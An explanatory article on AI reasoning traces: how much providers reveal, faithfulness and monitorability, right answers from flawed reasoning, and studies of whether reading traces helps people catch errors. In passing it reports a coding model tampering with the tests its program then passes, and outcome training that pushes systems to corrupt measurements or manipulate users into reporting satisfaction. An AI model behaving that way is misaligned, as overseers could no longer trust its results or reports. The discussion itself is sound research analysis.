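# The value of reading a language model's reasoning, beyond whether its answer is correct

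## What is a reasoning trace, and how much of it do people see?

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model generates between receiving a request and giving its final answer. Researchers also call it the model's chain of thought. Most leading models now produce one, and their developers market them as reasoning or thinking models. Companies differ in how much of the trace they let people read. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers, return it as plain text to the programmers who use their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the original and offer programmers a shortened version on request.

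A reasoning trace improves the answer even if nobody reads it, so the benefit of reading it is separate. A reader might catch an error, learn a method, fix a badly worded request or notice misconduct that isn't visible in the answer. They might also trust a wrong answer more because the reasoning looks careful. Which of these happens depends partly on what kind of text the reader gets, and everyday words like "thinking" and "explanation" don't distinguish between these kinds.

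### Why models write before they answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. If it has to start its answer at once, it can apply only the computation behind the first few tokens to a hard problem. If it writes out an equation first, it can compute the next step from that equation, and it can correct an earlier line in a later one. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, describes a single pass as having "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through".

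Developers introduced the reasoning step to make answers more accurate. They train models for it with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes commercial reasoning models as trained this way to give better answers on complex tasks such as mathematics and code. When the score depends only on the final answer, training doesn't reward a trace for being clear to a human reader. The only purpose DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* gives for the trace is improved accuracy. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the model generates its full thoughts to improve the response, and the interface then outputs summaries to give people some insight into the model's reasoning. On that account, the model would still generate its thoughts if people saw no summaries.

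The traces are long. Sun and colleagues measured four OpenAI models in 2025 and found between 25 and 46 tokens of hidden reasoning for every token of answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes the record of one request, a textbook problem about a ship's speed, in which 2,624 of the 2,950 output tokens the customer paid for were reasoning. In a sample from Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a Gemini model used 886 reasoning tokens even on an easy equation, x² + 4x + 4 = 0.

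### One problem, four texts

Suppose someone asks a model: "A jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? My friend thinks $96." An invented example shows four texts this person might get to read.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw trace | 80 after 20% off. Add 20% back: 80 × 1.2 = 96. Same as the friend's number. Hmm, but the 20% came off the old price, not off 80. Old price p, 0.8p = 80, p = 100. Check: 20% of 100 is 20, 100 − 20 = 80, ok. And 96 × 0.8 = 76.8, so 96 fails. Answer 100. |
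| Reasoning summary | Set up an equation for the original price, solved it, and checked the result against the discount. |
| Post-hoc explanation | The sale price is 80% of the original price. Dividing $80 by 0.8 gives $100. |
| Bare answer | $100 |

The raw trace is the reasoning exactly as the model generated it, including the false start. A reasoning summary is a shortened or rewritten version that the provider shows instead. The summary in the example is accurate, but it omits the wrong turn and the mention of the friend. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that the model writes after it has the answer. The one in the table is mathematically sound and probably the most useful of the four to somebody learning percentages, but it is a poor record of how this model reached $100, because it leaves out that the model first calculated 96.

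At Anthropic, one model does the reasoning and another writes the summary, which the first model never receives. Anyone who reads the summary is therefore relying on it to match the raw trace, and on the raw trace to match whatever produced the answer.

Readers can't tell from the tone whether they are reading a raw trace or a summary. Google Cloud's sample summary for a quadratic equation looks just like a raw trace. It is chatty, written in the first person, and includes a rejected attempt with the factors 1 and 4, the switch to 2 and 2, and three further checks of the solution. Google Cloud's guide also inconsistently describes the display in its Agent Studio console, first as "the full thinking process" and later as abbreviated output.

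Summaries also vary in how informative they are. OpenAI's example summary is for a question about the capital of France. It is nearly eighty words long, for a six-word answer, and includes a plan to add a hint of Parisian charm that doesn't appear in the answer. It doesn't explain why the answer is Paris. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, a guide to the Grok models from the company formerly called xAI, gives a sample summary for a problem about a projectile launched from a cliff. That summary includes the whole energy calculation, ending with an impact speed of 42.4 metres per second, and a reader with school physics could check every line.

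### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace includes the factors that determined the answer. Suppose a second model answers the jacket question with $96, and its trace reads, "20% of 80 is 16. 80 + 16 = 96." If we delete the sentence about the friend and the model then reliably answers $100, the friend's guess determined the first answer. The trace is unfaithful because it never mentions the guess, even though its arithmetic is correct. No one could discover this by reading the trace alone. Researchers use the same kind of comparison, rerunning a model with one thing changed, to measure how far real traces can be trusted.

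*Legibility* is how easily a person can follow a trace, whether or not it is faithful. The unfaithful trace for $96 is perfectly legible, while a faithful trace might consist only of "p.8=80→100 ✓ fr96→76.8 ✗", which records every factor that mattered but would confuse most shoppers. Length can also make a trace hard to follow, since few people will read 2,624 tokens to check a 326-token answer, even if each sentence is clear.

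*Monitorability* is how well an observer, either a person or another program, can predict or detect a given kind of behaviour by reading the trace. Suppose a company wants to know when its model gives in to figures that users suggest. If a trace contains "friend says 96, go with that", the observer can tell that the model did so. An unfaithful trace can also be monitorable. Suppose the model normally checks its result by working the discount forwards, but skips the check whenever it adopts a suggested number. Even if the trace never mentions the friend, an observer who has learned this pattern can flag the answer because the check is missing.

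A trace can also be readable and faithful without being monitorable. Suppose the raw trace in the table, which is easy to read, is also faithful about the price. It still gives no indication of whether the model will tell the user that the friend was wrong. Monitorability always depends on which behaviour is being monitored and who is observing, so a trace that is excellent for one purpose can be useless for another.

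*Overreliance* means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, like a shopper who accepts $96 because the arithmetic looks tidy. *Calibration* is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about ninety of them are right. Visible reasoning could improve calibration by exposing weak steps, or damage it by making every answer look well worked out.

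### From open traces to summaries

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and withheld the raw traces. DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, run it and read its raw traces. DeepSeek also provided the traces to customers who used its own servers, and its documentation at the time invited them to "view, display, and distill" the text. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, and fear of it is a large part of why other companies hide their traces.

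For a few months in 2025, some American companies also let users see a model's full reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned all of it, according to the Amazon Web Services guide *Differences in thinking across model versions*. The *xai grok 3 mini beta model card*, which the file-storage company Box wrote for its customers, lists raw traces as accessible in an April 2025 Grok model.

Companies later began to show less of the reasoning. Claude 3.7 had returned its full reasoning, but Claude 4 models returned summaries. Anthropic's *使用擴展思考進行構建*, the Chinese edition of an earlier guide, directs customers with a rare need for full Claude 4 traces to the company's sales team. OpenAI provided only summaries of the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, "for safety", according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. In May 2025, Sun and colleagues listed o1, o3,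 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 as models whose reasoning customers paid for but could not see. Grok later made a similar change, and its current models return only a summary, according to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building software on top of various models. Developers who had been reading the traces complained about some of these changes.

Anthropic's Claude models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return a summary of their reasoning unless the programmer turns it off. From Opus 4.7 onwards, the field that once held the full trace is empty unless the programmer asks for a summary.

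### What providers return at the end of 2026

The table shows what each company returns through its programming interface (API), which other people's software uses to send requests to a model.

| Developer and current models | Readable by default | Readable on request | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 | Answer only | Summary | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the conversation |
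| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | Answer only | Summary, or brief progress updates | Yes, of the full trace |
| Google: Gemini 4 | Answer only | Summary | Yes |
| SpaceXSI (formerly xAI): Grok 4.7 | Summary | No fuller version | Yes, on every reply from its Responses API |
| DeepSeek: V4 Pro | Reasoning trace | Nothing further to request | None; the trace is plain text |
| Moonshot AI: Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reasoning trace | Nothing further to request | None; the trace is plain text |

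Providers give customers encrypted copies of the reasoning because models now carry out long tasks in many steps. A model may search the web, wait for the result and then need its earlier reasoning to continue. If the provider has not stored that reasoning, the customer's software has to keep it and send it back. Customers of these services therefore often have the complete trace on their own machines, but only the provider can decrypt it. Anthropic's server decrypts the copy and puts the original back into the model's input. It returns an error if a block of reasoning comes back with different instructions, tools or messages from those that produced it.

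Customers also cannot get around the restriction by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. Several recent Claude models may refuse such a request, and Anthropic categorizes these refusals as "reasoning_extraction". For long tasks, the company offers progress updates, which are notes on what the model has just found and what it will do next. The model writes these notes for the person watching, so they are closer to a running commentary than to a trace, and the customer receives only a summary of each note.

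All these defaults apply to programmers. An app's users see whatever its maker passes on, which can differ even within one company. Google's API returns only the answer unless the programmer requests more, while Agent Studio, Google Cloud's console for trying out prompts, provides summaries by default in a panel that the user can expand. Anthropic recommends omitting the reasoning text when an app won't display it, because the answer then starts to arrive sooner, though the customer pays for the full trace either way.

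Access to the reasoning is simpler with open-weight developers. Moonshot AI's *use thinking models* and DeepSeek's *思考模式*, the newer Chinese edition of its guide, both describe a field next to the answer where programmers can read the reasoning. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware can read the raw trace, whatever the developer's API returns.

A sample in DeepSeek's guide gives a small example of what a reader might gain from the trace. A user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou and then in Guangzhou, and the model calls a weather function for each. The function is a dummy that returns "Cloudy 7~13°C" for every city. The only hint of this in the model's second reply is a remark in the trace that the result is the same as the one for Hangzhou. The answer itself is an ordinary forecast for Guangzhou.

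## What can reasoning add to an answer that is simply right or wrong?

A traveller who reads in a model's reasoning that Guangzhou has exactly the same weather as Hangzhou may decide not to rely on the forecast. A programmer who reads the same remark may suspect a dummy weather function and replace it. That would improve later answers, so it is worth doing even if today's forecast happens to be right.

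Readers can benefit in three other ways. They may notice conduct that the answer doesn't show, such as a coding model tampering with the tests that its program then passes. They may hold the provider to account by checking its claims about a model. And they may learn from the reasoning, as when a student has the answer but needs the method, or just enjoy following it.

Hidden reasoning has already limited outside scrutiny. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025), a test of medical diagnosis based on published case reports, measured how many of the reasons in each report also appeared in a model's trace. This wasn't possible for OpenAI's o3, because its API didn't return full traces.

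Reasoning stops providing only one of these five benefits, help in deciding whether to accept an answer, when the reader can check the answer another way. If the traveller can look out of a window in Guangzhou, the trace adds nothing to that decision, but the programmer still needs to know that the function is a dummy.

### How a bad method gives a right answer

Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is correct, but crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong because 13/34 is about 0.38. A teacher who reads the student's working on the first problem can predict the mistake on the second, even though the first answer alone would earn full credit.

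Cancelling the shared digit q turns (10p + q)/(10q + r) into p/r, which is correct only when r(9p + q) = 10pq. Both sides of that equation are 60 for 16/64, but they are 48 and 30 for 13/34. Of the 360 fractions below one that have this pattern and contain no zeros, the trick works for four: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A student who used it on a test made up of those four would get a perfect score.

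Language models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of unsound reasoning behind a small model's correct answers, and uses the 16/64 trick to illustrate one of them. In other cases the model tested a rule on a few numbers and declared it general, or got the sign of x wrong when the question asked only for its absolute value. In a "miracle step", the model works through confused algebra and then abruptly writes the correct result.

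To find out where the miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without writing out any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorized many of the answers during training, but this evidence is only a correlation. If they are right, success on a familiar problem is weak evidence of how the model will do on a new one.

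### How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning

For recent models, how often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning depends heavily on which flaws count. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI. The researchers asked for numbered steps, so the solutions were written for a reader and were not raw traces. AI models looked for the first false step in every solution, physicists separately did the same for about three quarters of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained an error.

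Most of these errors were harmless. Eight were in an approach that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't change the answer. The argument failed in only two solutions, about 1% of those with right answers. In one of them, about a violin with a mute on its bridge, the model correctly answered that a resonance frequency goes down, but its reason was that an amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. A reader who rejected every solution with an error would have discarded 22 right answers with harmless errors, along with the two whose arguments failed.

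These errors are also hard to find, even for a checker that has the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues gave the solutions to eight AI checkers, first without the correct answer and then with it. With the answer, the checkers flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers, but they got no better at finding errors in solutions with right answers. The researchers then told seven of the checkers that wrong answers were correct. In 98 of 177 cases where a checker had previously located the first error exactly, it now passed the solution. The checkers evidently relied on the final answer when they judged the reasoning.

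Flawed reasoning behind correct answers is much more common with weaker models and stricter markers. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), former olympiad medallists and specialists with relevant doctoral training marked solutions to olympiad problems by models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1. No model gave a fully correct solution for more than 14.3% of the problems on which its final answer was right. Improvement in models since then explains only part of the difference from the physics results, because these markers penalized missing proofs, which Yeadon and colleagues did not count as errors. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), an automatic score classed the reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers as flawed, but the models were tiny by current standards.

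The most striking figure in medicine comes from *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025), which reports that its best model diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis with about 95% accuracy, while experts judged nearly 68% of its reasoning incorrect. The figure is also one of the weakest, because the experts assessed explanations for only ten patients and the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) provides a larger and newer set of results. Reviewers found errors in the traces of 89 out of 1,008 evaluations, with rates from 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. That count includes traces that led to wrong diagnoses, so the rate among correct diagnoses could be different.

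### What is it worth to read before accepting?

A simple formula gives the average value, per answer, of reading the reasoning and then deciding whether to accept:

value of reading = a·h·G − (1 − a)·f·L − c

- a is the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct.
- h is the share of correct answers that the reader accepts.
- f is the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts, a measure of overreliance.
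- G is the gain from accepting a correct answer.
- L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer.
- c is the cost of reading.

A rejected answer scores 0, so someone who rejects every answer scores 0 overall. Someone who accepts every answer without reading scores a·G − (1 − a)·L.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. A correct answer saves an hour (G = 1), a wrong one wastes five (L = 5), and reading the reasoning takes three minutes (c = 0.05). Accepting every answer saves an average of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40 hours per answer. A reader who accepts 95% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones saves 0.855 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.605 hours. If the reader instead accepts 90% of the wrong answers, the saving falls to 0.855 − 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.355 hours. With these numbers, reading the reasoning saves more time than accepting every answer only if the reader accepts fewer than 81% of the wrong ones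 (f < 0.81).

The formula therefore depends on how well readers spot wrong answers, which researchers have measured in experiments with people. Expertise probably matters, since in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, the physicians who answered more of the medical questions correctly also tended to find more flaws in the model's rationales.

A program can also read the reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a model to judge each step of a solution, including the final answer, and had the system decline the 30% of questions with the lowest scores. The error rate was 2.7% on the remaining questions, compared with 14.1% when the system answered everything. This gives h ≈ 0.79 and f ≈ 0.13. With the same G and L, the value rises from 0.15 to 0.59 before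 subtracting the cost of judging.

The next table shows what happens at other accuracies if h, G, L and c stay the same.

| Accuracy (a) | Accept everything | Reject everything | Read, f = 0.4 | Read, f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.40 | 0 | −0.28 | −1.28 |
| 80% | −0.20 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.605 | 0.355 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

For the better reader, reading the reasoning works best when the model's accuracy is between about 70% and 97%. Below that range, so many answers are wrong that ignoring the model is better. Above it, the three minutes spent reading and the occasional rejection of a correct answer outweigh the harm from the rare mistakes. When accuracy is over 98%, even a reader who caught every wrong answer would do better not to read.

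Higher stakes can reverse this. If a wrong answer wastes 50 hours instead of five, then at 99% accuracy the better reader gets 0.69 and someone who accepts every answer gets 0.49. So reading may stay worthwhile for a drug dose long after it stops being worthwhile for a restaurant recommendation. The table is also based on f staying constant as models improve. If better models make subtler mistakes, f will rise and reading will lose value sooner.

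People who can check an answer directly seldom need the reasoning to decide whether to accept it. For example, a reader can test whether 13/34 equals 1/4 by multiplying 34 by 1/4, which gives 8.5, not 13. A perfect check accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones. If 90% of the answers are correct, it yields 0.85, counting the three minutes it takes, well above the better reader's 0.605.

Checks can be wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. Liu, Liu and Wright, in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, traced 63 supposed mistakes by o1 back to the original exam questions. In 26 cases (41%), the test was at fault because it had lost a necessary image or kept an ambiguity that the question's publisher later fixed.

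### Should people judge the process or the outcome?

Developers face the same choice when they train a model, because they can reward correct final answers or sound steps. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for the research organization Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for judging the steps. They point out that many important tasks have no outcome to check in time. Nobody can grade a forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades before acting on it. People trust such work because they understand how it was done. In the same way, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and its plan, although they had never watched an earlier copy unfold.

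Their other argument is that training on outcomes can encourage gaming. Any measurable outcome is a stand-in for what people want. If a capable system can raise its score more easily by corrupting the measurement than by doing the job, training on the score will eventually push it to do so. Judging each step on its merits removes that incentive, provided the judges understand the steps.

One could reply that good tests are enough. A teacher who adds 13/34 to the exam will catch a student who simplifies fractions by cancelling matching digits, without reading any working. A method that passes every test people can devise may be usable even if nobody understands it. Judging steps also requires expertise that people may lack. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts, which a developer can optimize for power consumption and area without knowing how to design a good layout.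 Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves concede that the history of machine learning is "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole on results replaced those that people had built from understandable parts.

Uesato and colleagues trained models on school word problems and found that rewarding final answers produced about as many correct answers as imitating human solutions, with far less human labelling. But at least 12% of the correct answers from models trained directly on final answers had a faulty step, compared with about 4% for the best method that supervised the reasoning steps. One such answer-trained model calculated the right number of face masks while stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

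The gap was smaller when Uesato and colleagues used the final answers to train a judge and then trained the model on the judge's scores. This cut the rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though no one marked the individual steps. They caution that mathematics is a favourable case because wrong steps there rarely lead to right answers. In other fields, a system can raise its score by behaving badly, for example by manipulating its users into reporting satisfaction.

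Liu and colleagues consider outcome rewards sufficient in mathematics but not in medicine, where they want the clinical logic to be as sound as the conclusion. Yet judging the process has helped in mathematics too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), feedback on individual steps worked better than feedback on outcomes at every amount of training data tested. Mang and colleagues rewarded a small model for meeting reasoning requirements specific to each problem, and it produced 71% fewer miracle steps than a model rewarded for final answers. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the share that the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the requirements and judged the results, so some of the gain could reflect its biases, although human checks found no sign of such bias.

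Uesato and colleagues' rule is to judge the outcome where a reliable and complete test exists, as with a thoroughly tested program, and to judge the process elsewhere, as with a forecast spanning decades. A medical diagnosis can call for both, because a later biopsy may confirm the disease but the doctor has to choose a treatment before then.

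## Does reading the reasoning help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A doctor who can't wait for the biopsy has to accept or reject a model's diagnosis without checking it. Reading the model's reasoning helps the doctor decide only if it widens the gap between the share of correct answers that readers accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. If both shares rise by the same amount, the reasoning has only made readers more willing to agree.

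Four experiments from 2025 and 2026, with more than 2,200 participants in total, studied how people use a model's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning generally made people trust the model more or agree with it more often, but did little to help them catch its mistakes. All four experiments have weaknesses, and the results of one are more favourable to raw traces than its abstract suggests.

### Judging answers that the reader can't check

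Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who can follow an explanation but can't work out the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly. Participants judged whether each of R1's answers was correct, and earned an extra $0.25 for each correct judgment.

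The study had five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either R1's raw trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted (h) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Value per answer, L = 1 | Value per answer, L = 3 |
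|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.031 | −0.511 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.105 | −0.435 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.075 | −0.435 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.080 | −0.500 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.104 | −0.365 |

The last two columns apply the formula to these rates. Half the answers are correct (a = 0.5), accepting a correct one gains 1 (G = 1), and reading carries no penalty (c = 0), so the value is (h − f × L)/2. Someone who rejects every answer scores 0.

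In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the raw reasoning trace accepted many more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. If the trace were only persuasive, it would have raised both. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was highest with the answer alone (47.3%) and lower with the trace (41.9%). These results are more favorable to reasoning traces than the paper's abstract, which calls them "persuasive but not informative". That description fits the post-hoc explanation better, since people who saw it accepted more wrong answers as well as more correct ones.

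Still, the trace didn't help people reject wrong answers. It only led them to accept more correct ones, and that benefit may be small. When a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good (L = 1), the trace adds 0.074 per answer under the formula. If a correct answer saves an hour, that is about four and a half minutes, which a person could easily spend reading the trace. When a wrong answer does three times as much harm (L = 3), every group scores below zero, so people would do better to ignore the model. With the raw trace, the score falls below zero once the harm from a wrong answer is about 1.4 times the benefit of a correct one.

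These participants were also much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the better reader in the earlier example, where the model is right 90% of the time. If the reader in that example had the participants' rates for the raw trace, reading would save less time than accepting every answer unread. This is only an illustration, because people might behave differently with a more accurate model or easier questions.

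### Would arguments on both sides work better?

People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer correct answers than people who saw the raw trace. These differences nearly cancel out, so both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for the group that saw only the answers. The two formats are equally valuable when L = 1, but the two-sided explanation is better when the stakes are higher (L = 3) because people accept fewer wrong answers with it.

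People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people who saw only the answers, but more of the answers they accepted were correct. The explanation therefore did not simply make people more suspicious. This is surprising, because the arguments against an answer could be quite generic. In the paper's example, R1 has correctly evaluated an integral, and the argument against its answer lists mistakes someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong and arriving at option B. DeepSeek V3 wrote these arguments from the problem and the answer alone, so it could not have pointed to a faulty line in R1's trace.

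The evidence is too weak to support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation truly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The summary also led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. Each rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so chance could easily shift it by ten percentage points. The rise in accepted correct answers with the raw trace is just large enough to be hard to dismiss as chance, but the fall in accepted wrong answers with the two-sided explanation, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is small enough to be chance. The paper gives no significance tests for either change.

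Participants also reported whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the post-hoc explanations and only 56.5% of the raw traces, although DeepSeek V3 had written the post-hoc explanations without seeing R1's reasoning. The published percentages imply a striking difference in how people used the traces:

- When people found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of correct answers and 84% of wrong ones.
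- When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted about 53% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones.

People who felt they understood the model's reasoning accepted nearly every answer, while people who didn't were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Feeling helped may have made the first group less careful. But the cause could also run the other way, because someone who notices a mistake in a trace is unlikely to call it helpful.

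The effect of seeing the trace may also depend on what people already know. On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with the answer alone and 58.9% with the raw trace. On problems where they said they knew the answer immediately, they did better with the answer alone (80.0%) than with the trace (63.6%). These subgroups are even smaller than the main ones, so the reversal is at most a hint that a long trace can distract people who don't need it.

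### Using the reasoning to solve a problem

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic questions like those in the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each question had an AI chat window beside it, which participants had to use at least once before giving their own answer. The AI was right on only five of the ten questions.

One group saw only the AI's answers, and another saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer. The third group saw a full trace first and then had to press a button to reveal the answer.

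| Average result | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting the chat was, from −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Neither kind of reasoning improved people's scores, though Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both would. People who saw full traces did clearly worse than the other groups. Yet both kinds made people trust the AI more and enjoy using it more.

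The experiment can't show whether the full traces caused the low scores in that group. The other two groups used GPT-5, which doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers picked questions on which both models scored five out of ten, but the models could still have differed in how clearly they wrote and in which mistakes they made. The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the delay should have helped by giving people a chance to form their own view first, but it also let people answer without ever seeing the AI's conclusion.

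The same problem affects the paper's finding that people who saw full traces were the most overconfident. They overestimated their score by 2.44 questions, compared with 1.74 for those who saw only answers. But both groups thought they had got about 7.9 questions right, and the full-trace group actually scored lower, so whatever lowered its scores also produced the extra overconfidence.

The comparison between summaries and bare answers is much cleaner, since GPT-5 provided both. The summaries made no detectable difference to scores but raised trust by about a fifth of a point. They also didn't help people recognize which of their own answers were right. People who saw only the AI's answers were 6.5 percentage points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, compared with 6.2 points for people who saw summaries. The summary group took 59 minutes on average and the answer-only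 group took 43, partly because the summary group had extra questions to answer about the reasoning.

### Information that the model lacks

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, found that seeing a model's reasoning made people less likely to overrule it when they knew a relevant fact that it lacked. Even an excellent model can give bad advice without such a fact, and its reasoning should help a reader who has the fact notice that it is missing.

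In one experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants could study ten past hiring decisions to work out what mattered. After 20 candidates, participants also received a third score, for personality fit, which carried more weight than either of the others. They knew the AI never received this score. For each candidate, they made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision, earning $0.075 each time they were right.

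| Result | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the third score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the third score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the third score, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone benefited from the extra information and agreed with the AI less often once they had it. But people who saw no reasoning gained more accuracy, and their agreement with the AI fell further, than people who saw reasoning. The people who saw reasoning had already made their own decision and knew what the AI was missing, yet they still adjusted less.

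People who saw the reasoning may have gained less partly because they started with higher scores and had less room to improve. According to Chen and colleagues, seeing the reasoning modestly improved decisions in the first 20 rounds, when people had no better information than the AI and did well to follow it. The rise in agreement with the AI from 77.3% to over 81% is therefore better evidence of overreliance than the difference in gains.

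People in this experiment also read a one-sided justification written in the style of a trace, rather than a raw trace. The researchers had a model rewrite Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning as three reasons that supported the final decision, phrased "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". The brief version contained only the first reason. Both versions therefore left out the kind of hesitation that could have warned a reader.

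In one example from the paper, the AI rejects a candidate partly because the company had turned down an earlier applicant with more education and the same experience. But the ten past decisions also include two applicants with identical scores, only one of whom got the job. This strongly suggests that something other than education and experience affected the decisions, yet this evidence appears in neither version of the reasoning. A reader who knew about personality fit would have had to go back to the past decisions to notice it.

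### Which errors do people miss?

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning to find out what readers overlook. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by step-by-step reasoning and a verdict on whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either error-free or had one of three flaws: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants first reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the model.

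| Reasoning | Reported an error, all verdicts | Reported an error, correct verdict | Reported an error, incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Here a verdict counts as "correct" if it matches the scenario's label in the moral dataset the researchers used, and that label reflects what the annotators thought.

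People caught about two thirds of the contradictions and invented details but only about 40% of the missing steps. That makes sense, because readers can see a contradiction on the page but have to work out what should have been there to notice a gap. Park and colleagues tested six AI models, which had the same difficulty. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning that these models wrote, at roughly 56% to 68% of the examples. Some of these gaps are probably harmless, such as steps that any reader would fill in, so the figures overstate how much people miss.

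Readers who missed a flaw trusted the model about as much as readers of clean reasoning did. Their average trust was 3.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.23 for readers of clean reasoning and 1.99 for readers who noticed the flaw. When the flaw was missing steps, 27.5% of participants overlooked it and gave a high rating for agreement or trust. For the other flaws, the share was about half as large.

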